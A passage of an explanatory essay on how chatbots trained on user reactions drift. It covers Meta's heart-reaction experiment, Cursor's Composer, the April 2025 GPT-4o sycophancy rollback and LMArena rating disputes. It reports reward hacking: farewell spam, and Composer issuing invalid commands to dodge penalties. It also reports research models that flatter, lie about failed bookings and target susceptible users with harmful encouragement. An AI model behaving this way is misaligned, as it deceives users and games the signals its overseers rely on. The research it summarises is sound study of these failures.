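The heart came out ahead, but the effect is modest. If 30% of new users normally stayed, odds 1.08 times as high would raise that to about 31.6%. Those odds are for a ten-point rise in the share of answers that receive a heart, which is enormous when only about 0.1% do. They compare people who hardly ever send hearts with people who send one for every tenth answer. People who like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back, in which case getting other people to send hearts would not make them stay.

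People sent hearts mostly when they were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often as a friendly way to end a chat.

### Turning hearts into a score

Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples. Each contained up to ten earlier turns of a conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer had received a heart or 0 if not. They raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate, and trained a small Llama model to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart.

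Because each label applies to a single answer, the team checked whether a model trained on these labels could still rank two answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. This test is easier than the real task because every prompt was equally likely to end up with a 1 or a 0, so the reward model could not use the topic to predict the label. In Meta's real data the topic is a strong clue, because users are much more likely to react with a heart after a personal conversation than after a question about spreadsheets.

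In the main accuracy test, the finished reward model scored an answer that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. The two answers usually came from different conversations, so the model may have succeeded partly by recognising the kind of conversation. Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

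The score was much better at forecasting hearts. The team scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in live tests. They suggest using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

For training, they combined the heart model with two reward models fitted to annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness, which used the Bradley–Terry formula, and one for safety. They needed the safety model partly because the heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely reward with hearts. Filtering such cases out of the data with a simple classifier helped only slightly, so the team kept them. A better filter might have helped more, since Peng and colleagues got a much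 larger effect by correcting labels than Han and colleagues got by filtering.

Each reward model had its own set of prompts and a weight that determined how much it counted. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version (about 9% of the total weight) and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version (about 23%). At each step, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty on drift. Meta drew the heart model's prompts from its production traffic, so the heart score could shape answers to any request Meta considered suitable for that set.

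### The live test

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The first row of results below comes from that test, and the next three come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Reactions compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
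| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even a large percentage gain adds few reactions. Per million answers, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280.

Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. If the scores are on the formula's own scale, the drops of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a moderate one about 52% of the time and to an aggressive one about 56% of the time. Both preferences are slight, but the loss is an average over all the test prompts, while the gain is 280 more hearts per million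 answers.

The evidence for the smaller gain in hearts is weak. Meta randomised users, but its significance test treats every prompt as independent, as if a million different people had each sent one. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the moderate version's gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, with a p-value of 0.034. But one user can send several hearts, all counted for the version that user was given, which makes the totals more variable than the test assumes. If one in ten of the people who sent hearts sent two and the rest sent one, the interval would include zero. The evidence for the 28% gain is much stronger, with an interval of 18.7% to 37.4%. That gain would remain significant unless the typical heart-sender sent about nine hearts.

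Han and colleagues chose the heart because it correlated with retention, but they don't report how either version affected retention. It is therefore unknown whether more users returned as the number of hearts increased.

### How a few conversations changed the tone

Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship. These uses also supplied most of the hearts in the training data. The reward model had learned that users there gave hearts mainly for warmth and a cheerful farewell. Training the chatbot then changed weights that are used in every conversation.

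The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The team confirmed the shift with a sentiment classifier on test prompts but did not break it down by topic. Length hardly changed. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their answers. In one comparison, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline answer ends by asking what is on their mind, while the answer the reward model scored higher leaves out the question, offers encouragement and points to a list of resources. In another, the user says hello, and the higher-scoring answer tells them it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

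The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often send hearts as they leave. The chatbot could say goodbye without the good conversation that normally comes first. At its worst, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues found visible hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate one already said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

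However, the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at the doubled rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%, while Meta measured a 28% increase. Most of the rest presumably came from the change of tone, which is harder to call a fault because plenty of people like a cheerful chatbot. Those who prefer a plain one couldn't influence the reward model, because a missing heart counts the same whatever the reason. The selection effect described earlier, in which a small group of enthusiasts outweighs everyone else, is strongest when users can only give positive feedback.

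Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high. That would probably stop a chatbot from saying goodbye to someone who has just started a conversation. It would have less effect on tone, since a gushing answer can be as helpful as a plain one.

### Why another Meta team stopped training on reactions

A second group at Meta tried similar signals on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions they built between January 2024 and April 2025 to increase engagement. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart or a thumbs-up, send a thumbs-down, or write a comment. They concluded that such models are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

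They give several reasons, most of which fit the earlier experiment. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and click it on the final answer, so the reward model learns to rate long answers above questions. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, which encourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The share of positive reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by detecting the use instead of judging the answer. The reward models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

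The team's twelfth version showed that a reward model's scores can be badly misleading. A reward model trained on conversations from real users scored the new version's answers above the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, a measure of how much active users engaged with the product fell by 2.9%, and the number of people engaging hardly changed. A second reward model, trained on conversations from Meta's internal testing, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which would have been a warning. Both reward models were based on annotators' preferences, not clicks, so user reactions alone cannot explain the failure.

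Nie and colleagues still used two of the signals, whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, but only to help choose among answers the models had already written. The best answers became training examples. The range of candidates limits how far this method can go wrong, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving towards whatever the score rewards.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found a similar difference with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They selected answers with a score that combined 26 predicted user behaviours. When they used the same score as a target for reinforcement learning, answers grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much, and simulated users disengaged more often. Selecting for agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined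 score's gain in predicted retention, so a product team watching only retention would have seen little wrong. But selecting for signals of this kind made simulated users write shorter messages. These users also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

The combined score was the only one tested that raised positive feelings and appreciation without changing negative feelings or distress. In a live test, a chatbot trained on examples chosen with this score kept more users. These results support using several signals, although the company was testing its own product and most of the results come from simulation. The score still applies the same weights to every user.

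### Signals closer to the result

Some reactions are harder to earn with charm, such as a user keeping the code a model wrote. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on what users do with the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

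Composer still learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written, and the number of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor counted invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

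Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions after training and Cursor's asked more, so we can't infer from either change how many questions users wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacks easier to catch because real users complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is easier to approach when the reward is based on whether users keep the model's code than when it is based on heart reactions.

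### When a few users reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when some users reward answers that harm them. They started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, a training method designed for ratings of individual answers made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

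The experiments covered about 128,000 opening situations of four types. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, they asked a chatbot to book a flight or something similar but couldn't see that the booking system was broken. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

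Williams and colleagues first assumed that harmful answers could win over every user. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, playing down the risks of bad decisions and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

Few real therapy clients would behave like that, so the researchers then made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting susceptible. They wrote background notes that made these users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

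Suppose 98 of 100 users are pleased only by good advice and the other two only by harmful encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone the same can please at most 98 of them, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. In the experiment, the text of the conversation was enough to distinguish them, and the effect persisted in a variant where the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. A single training signal can therefore produce very different behaviour towards different people, as long as something in the prompt separates them. The ability to tell users apart would also let a chatbot mention the Pell Grant only to students who seem to need it.

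Williams and colleagues used no real users, partly because deploying such models on people would be unethical, and they wrote the situations so that manipulation would be rewarded. The models were small by today's standards, though the team saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

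Later work has repeated the general finding with other simulated users. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models became markedly less honest after training on feedback from a population in which just 10% of users were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar loss of honesty after training on conversations that biased users preferred, and acknowledges that those users were simulated.

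*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for conversations that could lead people to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set that real users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. So some people reward the kind of answers that worried Williams and colleagues. The study did not train a model on these ratings, and it measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Some users may also knowingly prefer to be told what to do.

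Preventing the problem was harder than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A company would find this harder to notice.

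The problem did not show up on standard tests either. When 2% of the simulated therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks do not include the kind of users the model had learned to treat differently, so a company would have had to examine the model's answers to those users to find the problem.

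## Judging a new model by average approval

OpenAI's last check before releasing a new version of its chatbot is an A/B test. Williams and colleagues' chatbot would probably have passed one, because the few simulated users who got harmful advice from it approved of it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that had done well in its A/B test, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

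OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company watched early reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

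In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two explanations, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

In its longer post, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measures.

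An added signal can have this effect even if it doesn't change which answer scores higher overall. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher, and the starting model writes both equally often. With all the weight on the primary signal and a weight of 0.2 on drift, the formula given earlier implies that the trained chatbot flatters people less than 1% of the time. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the frank answer still has the higher combined score, but only by 0.2, and the chatbot flatters people 27% of the time.

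Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT‑4o for some time. OpenAI launched the model based on the test results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

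OpenAI is a reliable source for the dates, the contents of the update, the test results and its own decision. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is weaker evidence, and the company called it an "early assessment". It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" in combination and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation directly. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was, because OpenAI described training on thumbs clicks as normal practice in the shorter post and described the signal as an addition in the longer one. The explanation is still plausible, because Meta's Love Reaction test also traded helpfulness for warmth.

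According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the New York Times later reported that the winning version, known inside the company as HH, did best in A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it, calling it too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, better tests alone would not have prevented the launch, because the company had already been told about the problem.

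OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, try out some versions with volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its release notes now list fairly small changes, such as the January 2026 edit to GPT‑5.2 Instant's personality, so it has at least partly kept the promise about announcements. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a tester's doubts would now stop a launch, because cancelled updates usually aren't made public.

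OpenAI was still under commercial pressure in October 2025. According to The Decoder, its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition that month, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. It had also made GPT‑5 warmer because people missed GPT‑4o's manner, and some had asked for the change. A warmer tone is not necessarily sycophantic, but a company with a target for daily users has a strong reason to trust an A/B test that shows people coming back.

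### How the average can rise while advice gets worse

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that users seek personal advice in 5% of conversations, and that a company compares an old model with a new one.

| | Share of conversations | Approval, old model | Approval, new model | Sound advice, old model | Sound advice, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 95% | 80% | 82% | – | – |
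| Personal advice | 5% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| All conversations | 100% | 80% | 82.4% | not measured | not measured |

The change in average approval is

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

With 10,000 conversations for each model, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.6 points, so the company can be confident that the improvement is real. But the new model also gives unsound advice to 1,000 more people in every 100,000 conversations.

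Personal advice makes up so little of the total that even strong disapproval would barely affect the average. If approval of the advice had dropped from 80% to 45%, the average would still have gone up by 0.15 points. A company can deal with this by reporting approval for each topic separately.

Breaking approval down by topic would not help in this example, though, because approval rose most for personal advice. Personal advice accounts for about a fifth of the gain but only a twentieth of the conversations, so a product manager might well conclude that the new model is especially good at it. To see the harm, the company has to measure whether the advice is sound, which means asking someone other than the person who received it.

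This need not be expensive. If experts read 100 advice conversations from each model, they would probably find about 70 sound answers from the old model and 50 from the new one, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The company has to select those conversations deliberately, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about five that involve advice. It also has to know in advance which topic to check. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

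The real share of such conversations is uncertain. OpenAI's study classified 1.9% of messages, about 49 million a day in mid-2025, under relationships and personal reflection, but people also ask for personal advice under other headings, such as health. The worst outcomes are far rarer. The New York Times identified nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot did not necessarily cause these crises, but 50 cases are too few to noticeably change an average over hundreds of millions of people.

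### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

The invented example assumes that people approve more of worse advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this assumption with 2,405 people in the United States.

Researchers first measured how often 11 chatbots, including GPT‑4o, endorse what a user has done. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be wrong, but the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. In a case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT‑4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

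The paper's headline figure is that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be the average gap, in percentage points, across three sets of questions. In the Reddit set, the human rate is zero by design, which makes the gap as large as possible. On ordinary requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models still endorsed it far more often.

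The team then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had found at fault in a dispute, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7.

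| | Tone varied (804 people) | Stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Each participant saw only one version, as in an A/B test. A company that ran the live chat as a product trial would have recorded higher ratings and a greater wish to return for the sycophantic chatbot, and released it. It would not have recorded the outcomes in the first two rows, because companies don't ask users whether they now intend to apologise. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who received the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those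 who received the sycophantic one.

Making the reply sound less friendly did not change its effect on people's judgement. Telling them that an AI had written it did not change the effect either, although they then trusted the reply less and rated it lower. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and people who saw their adviser as objective were influenced more.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so their results can't show how much of each gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. They explain that they left out a neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the team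 deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and in some of them the participant may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions after one short conversation, and Americans' ideas of when to apologise may not apply elsewhere.

The results are still a problem for average approval, but a different one from the disagreements among users described earlier. A pooled reward model fails the poorer student because most other people want something else. In these results, people liked sycophancy about equally whatever their age, personality or attitude to AI, so a company that split its A/B results by user group would probably find the sycophantic version ahead in most groups. People can prefer an answer that leaves them worse off, by their own later judgement or someone else's, and the utilities in the theory of distortion do not distinguish what people prefer from what is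 good for them.

This also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a company measures that by whether people return, it may reward the same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, and HH reportedly won because users were more likely to come back to it. Asking people a month later whether the advice had helped would be closer to the goal, but fewer would answer, and someone who never heard the other side of a quarrel may still think the advice helped.

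### Llama 4 and the LMArena ratings

AI companies also judge models by strangers' votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, compare two models without knowing which ones they are. The site uses a Bradley–Terry fit to turn their votes into a single rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

In April 2025 Meta entered a model named Llama‑4‑Maverick‑03‑26‑Experimental on LMArena, where it ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public release of Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the version on LMArena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers people had compared. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025)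 noted that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

LMArena added the public version, which came 32nd, below models that were many months old, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top. He added that Meta preferred to rely on what its own users say they want and what their behaviour reveals, which are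 much the same signals that misled OpenAI that month.

The two Mavericks show how much a model's rank can depend on its manner. To estimate this, LMArena adds a term for style to the usual formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \gamma\,[\,s(A) - s(B)\,]\big).$$

Here $s$ measures a feature of the answer, such as its length or number of headings, and $\gamma$, which the site estimates from the votes, is how much that feature helps an answer win. The ratings $r$ then describe what is left after accounting for style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that after the site controlled for style, positive tone and emoji, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok‑3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

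The correction relies on a debatable judgement about what counts as quality. A long answer may win because length impresses voters or because it contains more useful information, and the formula treats both as style. It also uses one $\gamma$ for all voters, so it subtracts the average taste for long answers from everyone's votes, including those of people who prefer short ones. In August 2025 the site left the correction out of its search ratings, where it had noticed that style had different effects.

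### Private tests and the site's reply

Soon after the Maverick episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes on 243 models and found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta had tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the site. They disclose that they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

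Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that 27 identical models each receive a rating that is off by about 10 points through luck. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high, which is enough to predict a 53% win rate in an even contest.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain shrinks towards zero as new people vote. It objected that the paper's simulation, in which private testing added more than 100 points, used a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It also denied favouring anyone, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site could handle,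 and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, but if visitors really prefer one of the 27 versions, perhaps because it is chattier, it will keep its lead however many people vote. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It is one only if the model voters like most is the best one, and the experimental Maverick is a good reason to doubt that.

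Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. They counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%.

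To test the value of the site's data, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. When the data's share of the training set rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that a language model grades the answers to Arena-Hard's 500 fixed questions, so the result is little evidence of how human visitors would vote. That objection is sound for ratings, but the experiment does suggest that a model can learn a good deal from the site's data about what does well on this kind of question.

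### Arena's rules since then

The site has changed several practices that critics complained about. Under its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), models with higher scores appeared in more comparisons. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every public model typically had the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. A company that wants a rating listed shortly before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the rated and released models are identical, and Arena removes the rating if they turn out to differ. This rule would have caught the Maverick case if Meta had entered its model under those terms.

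Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private result and to limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time, but it has done neither. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, companies may still test several versions anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a version. Arena marks the rating of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This corrects for luck, but not for a company having picked the version that voters found most charming.

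Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other changes. In September 2025 the site began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it added terms to the formula to account for two biases it had found in votes cast during ordinary chats, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. It now publishes separate ratings for expert-level prompts, which are 5.5% of the total, and for eight occupational fields such as medicine and law. A doctor can see which models do well on medical questions, but the categories group prompts rather than voters, so two people who want different answers to the same medical question still contribute to one rating.

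Since June 2026 Arena has also rated models on how they behave in longer tasks, using signs such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for a retry or object. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. These measures depend less on charm than votes do, but they have also needed fixes. Until late September, a score for how well a model responds to users' corrections gave credit only for fixing a mistake after a complaint, and none for getting things right the first time.

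## Style settings, memory and the remaining default

Arena publishes the same ratings for everyone, but a chat product can adapt to each user if it has information about what they want. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions, pick a preset style, adjust warmth and other traits, and let the product remember things from earlier chats.

All these features change the model's input. The weights, and the reward signals that shaped them, stay the same for everyone, so a setting works much like a sentence the user types at the start of every chat.

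### Instructions, presets and tone controls

Custom instructions are text that a user writes and ChatGPT applies to all of their chats. The limit is 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 characters on the other plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. A nurse could write that she wants drug doses in milligrams and dislikes bullet points.

OpenAI writes the text of each preset, and the user only chooses one. OpenAI's help page lists Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago and hasn't answered, the Efficient version of ChatGPT replies that an hour without an answer is not unusual. The Friendly version tells them that they probably are overthinking it, but that this is "not a moral failing". OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s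 personality*, a guide for software developers, likens the presets to a personality that a developer writes into the system prompt. A preset doesn't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules, and it has little effect on things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as a draft email or code.

On 19 December 2025 OpenAI added finer controls, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, or leave each at its default. Someone who prefers article summaries as paragraphs can turn lists down once instead of asking every time. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes what the controls do but not how they work. Presumably they add text to the input, as the presets do.

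OpenAI intends the lower warmth setting to make the tone neutral without making answers shorter or less complete. This would suit people who dislike the cheerfulness that Meta's chatbot learned from Love Reactions. The setting probably wouldn't protect anyone from sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that an endorsement in a mechanical tone affected people's judgement as much as one in a warm tone.

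OpenAI explained the presets on 12 November 2025, the day it released GPT‑5.1 (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that with more than 800 million users the company was "well past the point of one-size-fits-all". She conceded that eight personalities could not cover everyone, but said OpenAI's research had found that many people prefer a few simple choices to a long list of settings. She also admitted that custom instructions had not always worked. A user might tell ChatGPT not to use em dashes and still get them, or define a personality that faded as the conversation went on. OpenAI said GPT‑5.1 would follow such instructions more reliably.

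Simo's post also points to a weakness of settings that apply to every chat. She wrote that most people want both empathy and directness, depending on the subject, and would rather have one assistant that adapts than several personalities. Someone who picks Efficient for its spreadsheet answers will also get it when they ask about a divorce, unless they change the setting or ask for a different style. And in PRISM, the qualities participants called important in advance only weakly predicted which answers they rated highly.

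She also argued for a limit on customisation. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, and that this would be a bad idea. She said one of the central questions OpenAI debates is where to draw that line.

### How one preset changed the shared model

All users share the same weights at any given moment, but OpenAI also trains the model to behave well under its presets, and that training changes the shared weights. The effect became visible with a preset called Nerdy. Its system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. From GPT‑5.1 onwards, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. OpenAI compared training answers with and without such words and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to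 the answers that mentioned creatures.

ChatGPT's Nerdy preset produced only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Goblin mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The other third of the mentions went to people who had not chosen the preset. OpenAI concluded that later training had spread the habit, though some of these people may have been writing fantasy stories.

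OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT‑5.5, which never had the preset. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that goblins were more common in GPT‑5.5 than in GPT‑5.4. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but if a preset rewarded flattery, the same process could make ChatGPT a little more flattering for people who had chosen Professional, which a company would find much harder to notice.

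OpenAI also uses information from custom instructions to improve the shared model, for example by teaching it to follow instructions without overdoing it, though users can opt out.

### What ChatGPT remembers

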